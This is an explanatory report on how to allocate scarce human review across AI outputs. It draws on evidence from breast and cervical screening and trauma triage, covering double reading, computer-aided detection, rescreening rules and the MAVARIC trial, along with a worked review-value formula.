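# Dividing limited human review among AI outputs: evidence from medical screening

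## The allocation problem and the terms needed to follow it

Review allocation is the task of deciding which of an AI system's outputs a person will check, and how closely, when there are too many for people to check them all. The outputs may be X-ray readings, draft replies to patients, answers to customers' questions or changes to a program's code. The review budget is the fixed amount of human time available for checking. If a system produces 10,000 readings a month and doctors have time to check 1,000, then 9,000 go out unchecked, however the 1,000 are chosen.

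The rule matters because errors are unevenly distributed. A system may be wrong on one in ten cases of one kind and one in five hundred of another, and it often gives some signal of which is which. People can use that signal to sort cases by how hard they look and give each group a different amount of attention, which is called triage. The obvious policy is to have people review the cases that look hard. This can fail because the system gets some cases wrong that it rates as easy, or because cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for the reviewer, so that review helps little. Whether the policy is right therefore depends on numbers that are scarce for most uses of AI. Medical screening can supply some of them, because it has divided scarce expert attention among large streams of mostly normal cases for decades, and a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually.

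### Screening programmes and their vocabulary

A screening programme offers a test, usually at regular intervals, to people who have no symptoms. According to a World Health Organization guide (WHO, 2022), breast screening aims to reduce deaths and illness by finding cancers early, while cervical and bowel screening aim to prevent cancers by finding and treating precancerous changes. Oregon State University's *Screening and Diagnostic Testing* notes that screening and diagnosis often use the same tests in different contexts. A mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is a diagnostic test for a woman who has found a lump and a screening test for a woman who has no symptoms.

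A screening test divides people into two groups without establishing who has the disease. Most go home until the next round, and the programme recalls a small group, meaning it calls them back for further tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 women attend and 60 of them have breast cancer.

- **Prevalence** is the share of cases in a pile that contain what the reviewer is looking for. Here it is 0.6%.
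- **Sensitivity** is the share of true problems that the reading flags. At a sensitivity of 80%, the programme recalls 48 of the women with cancer and sends 12 home.
- **Specificity** is the share of problem-free cases that the reading leaves unflagged. At 97%, about 9,642 of the 9,940 healthy women go home and 298 come back for tests they did not need.

The programme recalls 346 women, and about one in seven of them has cancer. The proportion is this low, despite a specificity of 97%, because the prevalence is low. The 3% of healthy women who are recalled outnumber the women with cancer several times over. If the same reader examined a pile in which 6% of the women had cancer, nearly two thirds of those recalled would have it. This matters for the rest of the report because triage deliberately creates piles with different prevalence.

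No test setting eliminates both false positives and false negatives. HealthKnowledge, a British online public health textbook, describes an "irreducible minimum" of both in any screening programme, and reports that the UK National Screening Committee therefore increasingly presents screening as a way to reduce risk.

At the time of the screen, nobody knows who the 12 missed women are. Some of them turn up later with interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate one in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging. A 66-year-old woman had a screening mammogram, and the original readers did not recall her. Four months later she found a lump. It was unrelated to the cancer, but the tests that followed revealed a 6 mm invasive tumour elsewhere. An AI system,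 run on the original images, had outlined that spot. Interval cancers are an imperfect count of readers' mistakes, since some tumours develop between screens. But they let a programme learn later about some of the cancers among the women it sent home, while someone who sends out unchecked AI answers often has no similar way to discover errors.

A reader's decision to recall is a yes or a no. AI systems for mammography can also give each examination a risk score, which rises with the estimated likelihood of cancer. A threshold is the score at which a case moves from one level of review to another. A programme might, for example, give examinations below the threshold to one radiologist and those above it to two. If the threshold determines who is recalled, lowering it catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. If it determines which examinations get a second reader, lowering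 it takes more of the readers' time. The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Emergency medicine has written rules for such choices. Ambulance crews must decide whether to take an injured person to the nearest ordinary hospital or to a trauma centre, which has specialised staff for severe injuries. Most injured people do not need a trauma centre, and the centres have limited room. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the American rules for this decision and defines its two errors. Under-triage is the percentage of seriously injured patients whom crews take to ordinary hospitals. Over-triage is the percentage of patients with minor or moderate injuries whom crews take to trauma centres. In screening terms, under-triage is 100% minus sensitivity, and over-triage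 is 100% minus specificity.

The crews use simple signs, such as a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two blood-pressure figures). This sign is equivalent to a risk score, heart rate divided by systolic pressure, with a threshold at 1. In pooled ambulance studies, 37% of seriously injured patients had the sign, and 85% of the others did not. Because a single sign like this misses most seriously injured patients, the guideline combines many signs, which gives a higher sensitivity than any one of them alone.

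Under-triage does more harm than over-triage. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults treated at a top-level trauma centre had 20% lower mortality in hospital and 25% lower mortality over a year. A needless trip to such a centre takes up a bed and some hours of a team's time. American trauma systems therefore aim for under-triage of at most 5% and accept over-triage of up to 35%. These limits vary. The Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10% under-triage, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives 50% as the upper benchmark for over-triage. The July 2025 revision of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to audit both rates when they check their rules for calling the trauma team. The College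 released a new edition in October 2026, which takes effect a year later.

The American limits of 5% on missed severe injuries and 35% on needless trips allow far more than seven needless trips for each miss, because minor injuries are much more common than severe ones. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario from 2009 to 2020, of whom 37,174 had severe injuries and 232,295 had clearly minor ones. Applied to those numbers, the limits would allow about 1,860 missed severe injuries and about 81,300 needless trips, or some 44 needless trips for each miss. The needless trips alone would have overwhelmed Ontario's trauma centres, which received only 53,870 patients directly in the whole period.

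Ontario's results were very different, with 63.5% under-triage, 12.3% over-triage, and barely more needless trips than misses. Ontario is an extreme case, but the targets are hard to reach anywhere. A systematic review cited by Newgard and colleagues found under-triage between 14% and 34%. New rules can also help less than hoped. When Ontario updated its criteria, under-triage fell by 15.2% immediately, then rose by 2.4% a year.

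These percentages depend on which group the analyst divides by. The Swedish study *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* examined a similar decision inside the hospital, whether to call the full trauma team. Under the older criteria, staff called no full team for 50 severely injured patients. Those 50 were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who did not get a full team, which would meet the American limit. They were also 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients, which is more than ten times the limit. The first figure is the error rate among cases that got less attention, and the second is the share of all serious cases that got less attention. Where serious cases are rare, the first figure will be low under almost any rule. A company that reports that 99% of its unchecked AI outputs are correct has given the first figure, but the share of all its faulty outputs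 that went unchecked could still be very high.

In Norway, the severely injured patients whom crews and hospitals miss often seem to be people whose accidents looked harmless. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that in 2023 no trauma team received 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24%), and 38 of the 254 died. Of those 38, 36 were over 64 and 37 had suffered low-energy falls, such as a fall from standing height. Some of this pattern reflects who dies of injuries in general, since older people with low-energy falls made up 71% of all the deaths in the registry. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about leaving cases that look easy unreviewed.

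Developers of medical AI have started to borrow these limits. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, published in August 2026, tested a system that advises people on how urgently they need care. Its developers found no agreed standard for remote advice, so they drew partly on the trauma figures and set their own limits before the analysis: under 5% under-triage for urgent cases, under 15% under-triage for non-urgent cases, and under 30% over-triage. They set a higher under-triage limit for non-urgent cases because mistakes there carry less immediate danger.

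### The value of a review

Tolerated error rates tell a manager when a system of triage is failing. They do not tell her which case to look at next. For that she needs an estimate of how much good one review does for the time it takes, which is its review value:

*review value = (chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × harm prevented) ÷ review time*

The terms in the numerator are multiplied together, so review value is zero if any one of them is zero. For example, a case that is almost certainly wrong has no review value if the reviewer cannot see the mistake. To use limited review time well, the manager ranks the cases by review value and works down the list until the time runs out. Researchers have also tried this approach on the answers of language models.

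In an invented example of how the formula works, a system produces 10,000 outputs and its reviewers have time to check 1,000. Every review takes the same amount of time, and every error does the same harm.

| Pile | Outputs | Share wrong | Errors in the pile | Share of errors reviewers catch | Errors caught per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks hard | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50% | 5 |
| Middling | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 80% | 1.6 |
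| Looks easy | 6,000 | 0.2% | 12 | 60% | 0.12 |

In this example, the obvious policy of reviewing the hard-looking outputs works best. Reviewers who spend all 1,000 reviews on that pile catch 50 errors, compared with between 10 and 11 if they pick outputs at random from the whole stream. Reviewers are least accurate on the hard pile, but they still catch the most errors there because its error rate is five times that of the middling pile and their accuracy is only somewhat lower.

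The policy still leaves most of the errors in place. Of the 172 errors in the stream, reviewers miss 50, and another 72, or 42% of the total, are in the 9,000 outputs that nobody reads, even though 99.2% of those outputs are correct.

Now suppose that hard-looking cases take three times as long to review, which is plausible because a person may need to look things up or ask a colleague. In the time that 100 ordinary reviews take, the reviewers get through only 33 hard cases and catch about 1.67 errors, compared with 1.6 in the middling pile. The hard pile's lead is now too small to rely on. If the reviewers caught 45% of the errors in hard cases instead of 50%, they would catch more errors in the middling pile. A manager who knew the error rates exactly but had only guessed at the review times could not tell which pile to assign reviewers to.

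For the other change, suppose that all reviews again take equally long, but an error in an easy-looking case does 50 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. This too could happen in practice, for instance if nobody looks at the easy cases again and mistakes there go uncorrected for longer. One hundred reviews of easy cases still catch only 0.12 errors, but weighted by harm these count as 6, which puts the easy pile ahead of the hard one at 5. The order flips when the harm is about 42 times as great. Anyone who judged the reviewers by the number of errors they found would think reviewing the easy cases was a waste of time, because a thousand reviews would catch a little over one error on average, and roughly three in ten batches of that size would catch none.

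The formula also counts only the errors that reviewers remove, but reviewers can add errors by overturning correct outputs. If they overturned one correct output in 100, then 100 reviews from the easy pile would add about one error and remove 0.12, while 100 from the hard pile would add 0.9 and remove 5. If the added and removed errors are equally harmful, reviewing the easy pile this way is worse than not reviewing it. Screening has some protection against added errors because a recalled person has further tests before any cancer treatment, but an AI output that a reviewer has wrongly changed may be used without further checks.

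How much harm an error does is partly a matter of judgement, as the differing trauma limits show. The other terms in the formula can be counted, and three of them can be measured in the medical cases. The first is the number of errors in the unread pile, which programmes learn from interval cancers or by having people read a random sample of that pile. The second is reviewers' accuracy on each pile separately. An overall figure is not enough, because a reader who finds 80% of cancers in an ordinary mix of mammograms may do better or worse on a pile that a machine has already sorted. The third is time per case. In one experiment that Schiaffino and colleagues cite, radiologists took 146 seconds per mammogram without AI support and 149 seconds with it. Those are averages over all the cases, whereas the choice between the hard and the middling pile in the invented example depended on how long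 each pile takes.

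## Reading every mammogram twice, by two people or by a person and a computer

In breast screening programmes in much of Europe, two trained readers examine every mammogram, including the great majority that look normal to both. This double reading is a uniform allocation of the review budget, so nobody has to guess which mammograms need a second look or choose a threshold. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes it as the European standard, whereas in the United States a single reader is the norm.

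Programmes differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision (unblinded reading) or not (blinded reading). Researchers have used "independent" for both, so "blinded" is the safer term. Programmes also differ in how they settle disagreements. Under arbitration a third reader decides, and under consensus two or more readers discuss the case. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, describe 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Some centres also discussed women whom both readers wanted to recall, to limit recalls. Double reading therefore includes some triage, because every mammogram is read twice but the readers' suspicions determine which small group of cases gets more attention.

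### What the second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of routine screening of 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Only the second reader spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers found. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms in a Dutch region that recalled a woman, without arbitration, if either reader wanted to. The second reader there added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616.

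| | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| England, first reader only | 8.0 | 4.76% |
| England, two readers with arbitration | 8.8 | 4.08% |
| Dutch region, first reader only | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Dutch region, two readers, no arbitration | 7.0 | 3.6% |

The increase in cancers detected was almost the same, at about 0.8 per 1,000 women, but recall rates moved in opposite directions. Arbitration explains most of that difference. If the English centres had recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, their recall rate would have been 6.19%. Arbitration spared about 17,000 women a recall. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, found the same pattern in 17 pooled studies of double reading. Double reading with arbitration raised cancer detection by somewhere between 2% and 15% and lowered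 recall by between 4% and 8%.

Most second readings change nothing. The English second readers looked at about 1,280 mammograms for each cancer they added, because nearly all the women had no cancer and the first reader had already found most of the cancers. Triage schemes are meant to reduce this work.

The added cancers also differ somewhat from the rest. In England, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), compared with 22.0% of the cancers that first readers found. The invasive ones were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm. Screening aims to find cancers early, but some of these tumours would never have caused harm, so the value of each extra detection is hard to judge.

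Both studies use the first reader's decisions as a stand-in for what a lone reader would do. Coolen and colleagues point out that people might read differently without a second reader.

### When both readers miss the same cancers

Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers. Out of 100 cancers, the first reader misses 20. If the second reader is as likely to catch those 20 as any others, she catches 16 of them and the pair misses 4. The joint miss rate is 20% × 20% = 4% only if the errors are independent, meaning that when one reader misses a cancer, the other is no more likely to miss it.

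Now suppose that 80 of the 100 cancers are plain and 20 are subtle, and that each reader misses 5% of the plain ones and 80% of the subtle ones. Each still misses 20 cancers (4 plain and 16 subtle). But together they miss 5% × 5% of the plain cancers, which is 0.2 of a cancer, and 80% × 80% of the subtle ones, which is 12.8. The pair misses 13 cancers instead of 4, and the second reader catches only 7 of the first reader's 20 misses. Their errors coincide because some cancers are hard for everybody, even though neither reader has influenced the other. If both missed exactly the same 20, the second reading would find no additional cancers.

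Real readers seem to be far from independent. In a Dutch study from the days of film mammography, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single radiologists had an average sensitivity of 63.9%. Two independent readers with that sensitivity would reach 87%, but pairs of radiologists who held a consensus discussion reached 68.6%. Part of the gap has other causes. The sensitivity figures count interval cancers, and some of those were invisible on the mammogram, so extra readers could not have found them. Blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision also became practical only with digital images, so the second reader may have been following the first.

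Norwegian data allow a better test, because two radiologists there score each examination separately. They score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5, and the examination goes to a consensus meeting if either reader gives a score of 2 or more. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. Screening found 3,024 cancers. Both readers had flagged 2,327 of them, and only one reader had flagged the other 697.

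If the two readers are equally good, each flagged about 348 cancers that the other missed, and each missed about 13% of the cancers that the other flagged. If their errors were independent, each would also have missed 13% of the cancers that the other missed, so both would have missed about 52 cancers. But 735 women whom both readers had passed as normal went on to have an interval cancer within two years.

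Most of those 735 cancers were probably not visible at the time of the screen. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists re-examined the earlier images and could see 20% to 25% of interval cancers. At that rate, both readers would have missed between 147 and 184 visible cancers, about three times as many as expected if their misses were independent. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, published in August 2026, reviewed 46 interval cancers and classed 17% as missed and another 22% as showing minimal but significant signs. These shares may be too high, since a reviewer who knows that a cancer is there finds it more easily. But the count also leaves out 1,650 cancers found at the next screening round in women whom both readers had passed, and some of those may have been visible at the earlier screen.

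Blinding second readers to the first reader's verdict is a relatively easy way to remove one cause of shared error. Cooper and colleagues studied second readers' decisions in 1.1 million English screens, about a third of them blinded. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, an unblinded second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8% of the time. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing that verdict made no difference. Seeing the first verdict therefore influenced second readers towards recall, and some false alarms skipped arbitration because the two readers agreed. Centres with blinding recalled slightly fewer women overall (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. But their first readers also recalled fewer women, which blinding can't explain because first readers have no earlier verdict to see, so the centres must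 have differed in other ways.

Tiredness could be another shared cause, if both readers reach the same women at the end of a batch. The English CO-OPS trial tested this by giving some second readers the batch in a different order. NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* reports that readers did not get worse over a batch. Over about 40 mammograms, they recalled fewer women and found as many cancers. The remaining shared cause is the difficulty of the images, which neither blinding nor reordering can change.

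Consensus meetings also miss some cancers. Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian study, 117 were in women whom at least one reader had flagged but the meeting had dismissed. Dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer that women passed by both readers had. A reader's overruled suspicion is therefore a useful sign of risk, and a programme with double reading gets it without extra work.

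### Software as a cheaper second look

Computer-aided detection was an attempt to have software, rather than a second person, take a second look at each mammogram. In the 1990s and 2000s, the software marked suspicious areas, and a radiologist decided whether any of them needed follow-up. American regulators approved it in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payments for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for under 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in Medicare patients by 2008.

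The best evidence for replacing the second reader with software came from the British CADET II trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Three English centres randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to one reader with the software, or to both methods, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women therefore had their mammograms read both ways, so the methods could be compared on the same images. Among these women, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and a single reader with the software found 198. Two readers recalled 3.4% of the women and one reader with the software recalled 3.9%, a difference of about 140 women out of roughly 28,000. The two methods did not find all the same cancers. Both must have found at least 170 of them, but each could have found up to 28 or 29 that the other missed.

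Results from routine American use were much worse. Seven facilities in three states adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and their biopsies rose by about 20%. Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, too few to distinguish that gain from chance. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a smaller rise in recall where centres adopted the software, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and no change in sensitivity.

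Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was nearly identical, and radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations in both groups. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, but one possible explanation for it is that readers pass over a visible lesion more often when the software has not marked it. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of the software at over $400 million a year.

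CADET II, the British study, compared one reader plus software with two readers, while the American studies compared one reader plus software with one reader alone. This difference does not fully explain their conflicting results. If the software did the work of a second reader, American radiologists should have found roughly 10% to 13% more cancers with it, as the English and Dutch programmes did with a second person. But CADET II cannot show how much the software contributed, because it included no women whose mammograms one person read without the software. Its readers may have been very good. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, notes that all of them had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and warns against generalising from them. At the seven American facilities, about half the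 radiologists read 2,000 or fewer a year.

Robert Nishikawa, then a researcher at the University of Chicago, argued that the American method could not have detected a benefit. His calculation appears in AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011). In his example, 100 new cancers appear each year, and readers miss 20 of them but find those 20 at the next annual screen. Each year they therefore find 100 cancers, 80 new and 20 missed the year before. If software then halves the misses, readers find 110 cancers in its first year, 90 new and 20 old. From the second year on, they find 90 new and 10 old, which is 100 again. The detection rate returns to its original level even though ten women a year now learn of their cancer a year earlier.

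This is a good objection to using detection rates, so the two equal rates of 4.1 per 1,000 are weak evidence. It also weakens the sensitivity figures, because Lehman and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if it came to light within a year and before the next screen. But software that found cancers earlier should also have reduced interval cancers, and these were slightly more common with the software than without it (0.76 against 0.62 per 1,000), though the difference could be due to chance. The objection also doesn't explain why recalls rose at the seven facilities.

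Nishikawa preferred studies in which a radiologist records a decision, then looks at the computer's marks and decides again. In seven large studies of this kind, sensitivity rose by 9.3% and recall by 12.4%. He acknowledged that this design has its own bias, since a reader who expects the marks may give the mammogram only a cursory first look. CADET II partly avoided this bias because readers knew they would get no computer output in a small fraction of cases.

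The software's many false marks and its weakness on subtle cancers probably limited its value. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women while making between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, which the radiologist would have to dismiss without also dismissing the useful one. Taylor, Champness and colleagues, in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*, give the weakness on subtle cancers as one possible reason why the marks had no detectable effect in their British experiment. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, had 19 radiologists read the earlier mammograms of 31 women with interval cancers, mixed with 89 negative ones, first without the software and then with it. The share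 of readings that identified the cancer rose from 32.2% without the software to 42.1% with it, so more than half still missed the cancer.

Newer AI may make errors that overlap less with people's. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, published in 2025, examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for cancers the human readers missed. Because the researchers selected these cases for disagreement, the sample cannot show how many cancers both would miss.

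### Where the readers' time goes

The gain from removing one of a programme's two readers depends on how much of its radiologists' time is spent reading. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, estimated this for Norway, where 16 centres screened about 247,000 women in 2024. Recorded readings averaged 41 seconds, excluding those over ten minutes, but the researchers assumed one minute per reading to avoid an underestimate. They also assumed five minutes for a consensus discussion among two or three radiologists, and an hour of one radiologist's time for each recalled woman.

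| Task | Share of women | Radiologist time per woman | Person-years in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings | 100% | 2 minutes | 6.5 |
| Consensus | 7.2% | 12.5 minutes | 2.9 |
| Assessment after recall | 3.2% | 60 minutes | 6.2 |

The 3.2% of women who were recalled took up about 40% of the time. Replacing one reader with AI would save half of the 6.5 person-years of reading. That saving is only 4.5% of the total workload of the centres' radiologists, who also see women with symptoms.

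A rise in recalls could easily cancel the time saved by dropping one reading. If the recall rate went from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessments would take 10.8 person-years instead of 6.2. That adds 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 saved. Dropping one reading saves a minute per woman and a recall takes an hour, so one extra recall for every 60 women cancels the saving. Norway would therefore break even at a recall rate of just under 5%, or about 4.3% if a reading takes the recorded 41 seconds. An increase of half a percentage point, the difference in CADET II, would cancel 30% of the saving. If more disagreement sent 10% of examinations to consensus instead of 7.2%, that would add 1.2 person-years.

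Under the same allowances, at a minute per reading, the English programme spent about 21 hours on second readings for each extra cancer found, not counting arbitration. This time costs less than it might seem, because according to Coolen and colleagues, radiologists accounted for under 10% of the €66 cost of a Dutch screening examination in 2014.

A programme could instead use a second reader only for examinations with high AI risk scores, as Sweden's MASAI trial did. Hovda and colleagues warn that this makes the time saved harder to predict, because low-risk mammograms may be quick to read and high-risk ones slow, so halving the number of second readings could save much less than half the time spent on them.

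## Cervical smears: rechecking a random tenth and leaving the lowest-ranked slides unread

In cervical screening, most samples get one careful reading instead of two, so a missed abnormality is usually found only if someone looks at the slide again. A nurse or doctor takes cells from the cervix, a laboratory puts them on a glass slide, and a cytoscreener (a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells) searches the whole slide under a microscope. In *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), this search took about 5.4 minutes a slide in a Manchester laboratory. In England in 2008–09, only 6.7% of the women screened had an abnormal result. The most important findings are precancerous changes of grade 2 or worse, which doctors treat. These are called "treatable lesions" below, and those of grade 3 or worse "severe lesions".

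### The American rules

In February 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Walter Bogdanich on errors in medical laboratories, which opened with a 34-year-old mother's death from cancer. According to CAP Today's *Past now present with*, an article that year on smear testing eventually led to a federal law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Not everyone thought the law was proportionate. *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours deregulation, calls the press coverage naive and sometimes sensational.

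One rule under this law limits each person to 100 slides in 24 hours. Over an eight-hour day that leaves 4.8 minutes a slide, less than the Manchester screeners took. Laboratory owners had objected to such caps before the law passed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, the head of a Californian laboratory argued that a flat limit would penalise slower readers, because employers would prefer to hire people who could reach it. Federal guidance now tells laboratories not to treat the cap as a target, and supervisors must set a personal limit for each reader. In New York, the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would limit readers to 80 cervical slides a day. England instead limited time at the microscope to five hours a day, which gives readers no reason to hurry.

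Another rule requires laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the slides that readers have called negative. An experienced person must do this before the laboratory reports the results, and the first readers should not know which slides will be selected. The selection is not purely random, because it must include some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Regulators enforced the new standards. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, they closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994, fewer than 1% of those certified.

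### What a recheck can catch

A random tenth of the negative slides contains, on average, a tenth of the missed abnormalities, so even a perfect second reader would leave about 90% of them uncorrected.

British laboratories chose to recheck every negative slide quickly. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, describes this rapid review, for which the original recommendation was 60 seconds a slide. Its advocates preferred it to fully rescreening 10% of the slides because studies had found it at least as good at preventing missed abnormalities. By 1999, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones used it.

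In the part of the Manchester trial where people read slides in the ordinary way, first readers passed 21,680 slides as negative. Rapid review and the checks that followed changed 100 of these to abnormal, 10 of them high-grade. At about 1.7 minutes a slide, the rapid reviews would have taken about 600 hours. A full rescreen of a random tenth would have taken about 190 hours and found roughly 10 of the 100, so rapid review found about three times as many per hour. The full rescreen would also have found an unknown number of abnormalities that rapid review missed. But a rapid review takes 31% as long as a full reading, so it finds more per hour if it catches more than 31% of what a full reading would.

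American supervisors also use the rescreened tenth to judge individual readers, but the samples are small for that purpose. At the Manchester pace, a reader would pass about 3,900 slides in six months, and a supervisor would recheck 390 of them. At the Manchester miss rate, those 390 would contain an average of 1.8 missed abnormalities. A typical reader would have three or more misses in the sample 27% of the time, while a reader with twice that miss rate would have two or fewer 30% of the time.

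### The MAVARIC trial

In the 1990s companies began to sell machines that scanned slides before a person saw them. Kitchener and colleagues tested two of them. The ThinPrep Imaging System picked out 22 small areas of each slide for the screener to look at. The FocalPoint system picked out 10, and it also ranked the slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. It marked up to a quarter of them as needing "no further review", so a laboratory could file them as negative without anyone reading them. With either machine, a screener who saw something suspicious in the selected areas then searched the whole slide.

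The trial included 73,266 samples taken in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009 and analysed 72,837. The researchers randomly assigned 24,566 of these to ordinary manual reading and 48,271 to two readings, first with a machine's guidance and then manually. Screeners left no marks on a slide during the guided reading, and a coordinator then put it back among the others, so the manual reader did not know that anyone had seen it. The more abnormal result determined the woman's care. Women with high-grade results went for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Those with low-grade results generally went only if they also tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer.

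Manual reading found 660 treatable lesions and guided reading found 608. Both methods found 577 of these lesions, manual reading alone found 83, and guided reading alone found 31. Guided reading was therefore 92% as sensitive as manual reading (95% confidence interval 89% to 95%). If manual reading finds 79% of treatable lesions, as an earlier estimate suggested, the loss in sensitivity is 6.3 percentage points, more than the 5-point limit the researchers had set in advance. For severe lesions, guided reading was 95% as sensitive. Its overall specificity was slightly higher, at 97.3% against 96.8% for manual reading.

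Most of the misses were human errors. A panel re-examined 61 lesions that only manual reading had caught and found that the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells in 46 cases. Some of these slides had few cells, and others had abnormal cells at the edge of the selected area, but the panel found no explanation for nearly a quarter of the slides it looked at again. All five screeners who used the machines called the work more monotonous than manual reading, which Kitchener and colleagues suggest may have lowered their vigilance.

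Guided reading saved time, but estimates of how much depend on the method of measurement. It was three to four times as fast as manual reading when researchers timed individual slides, but only about twice as fast in screeners' own records of whole working days. Because screeners also had rapid reviews and other duties, they read 66 to 75 slides a day instead of 40 to 42, an increase of 60% to 80%. The American cap allows for such savings by counting a slide as half if the reader looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if a full reading follows, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. A reader could therefore pass up to 200 slides a day on guided reading alone.

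Kitchener and colleagues recommended against adopting guided reading because it missed more lesions than manual reading, cost almost the same per lesion found (about £2,900 against £2,800), and was less popular with screeners. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues also advise against it for primary screening in the journal article on the trial, *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*.

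The evidence was mixed. Scottish researchers evaluated the ThinPrep machine using about 110,000 samples in six laboratories. They found similar sensitivity with and without it and judged it safe. But they compared abnormal readings rather than confirmed disease, and they did not have the same slides read both ways. MAVARIC is stronger on both counts, although it took place in a single laboratory.

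### The slides that needed no further review

The trial's results were much better for the slides that the FocalPoint system would have left unread. People read all of them anyway, so the researchers could see what the laboratory would have missed. They recovered the rankings of 20,882 slides.

| FocalPoint ranking | Slides | Treatable lesions | Lesions per 1,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 3,028 | 205 | 67.7 |
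| Second | 3,238 | 41 | 12.7 |
| Third | 3,270 | 29 | 8.9 |
| Fourth | 3,303 | 18 | 5.4 |
| Lowest fifth | 3,474 | 18 | 5.2 |
| No further review | 4,569 | 10 | 2.2 |

Leaving the lowest-ranked group unread would have spared readers 21.9% of the slides and missed 3.1% of the treatable lesions. Reading those slides had low review value, because a full manual reading of the group takes about 41 hours for each treatable lesion in it, compared with 1.3 hours in the highest fifth. Staff time per slide on the FocalPoint system was nearly the same in all five ranked groups, so a laboratory that leaves a fifth of its slides unread saves about a fifth of its first-reading time.

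Eight of the ten lesions in the unread group came from the 829 slides that were not routine screening samples, such as those from women under follow-up for an earlier abnormality. The other 3,740 slides, all routine, contained two. If the laboratory had let the machine clear only routine samples, it would have missed 0.9% of the treatable lesions in those samples and still left 22% of the samples unread. ThinPrep's guided reading cut first-reading time by about 55% but found 8% fewer lesions. The 0.9% is based on only two lesions, but the comparison suggests that the machine did better when it cleared slides by itself than when it guided human reading.

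These counts include only lesions found through some reading or follow-up, so they omit any that both the machine and the readers missed. An Italian study that Kitchener and colleagues cite did find a similarly low rate. Its reviewers looked quickly at 24,503 slides marked for no further review and judged 31 (about 0.1%) clearly suspicious.

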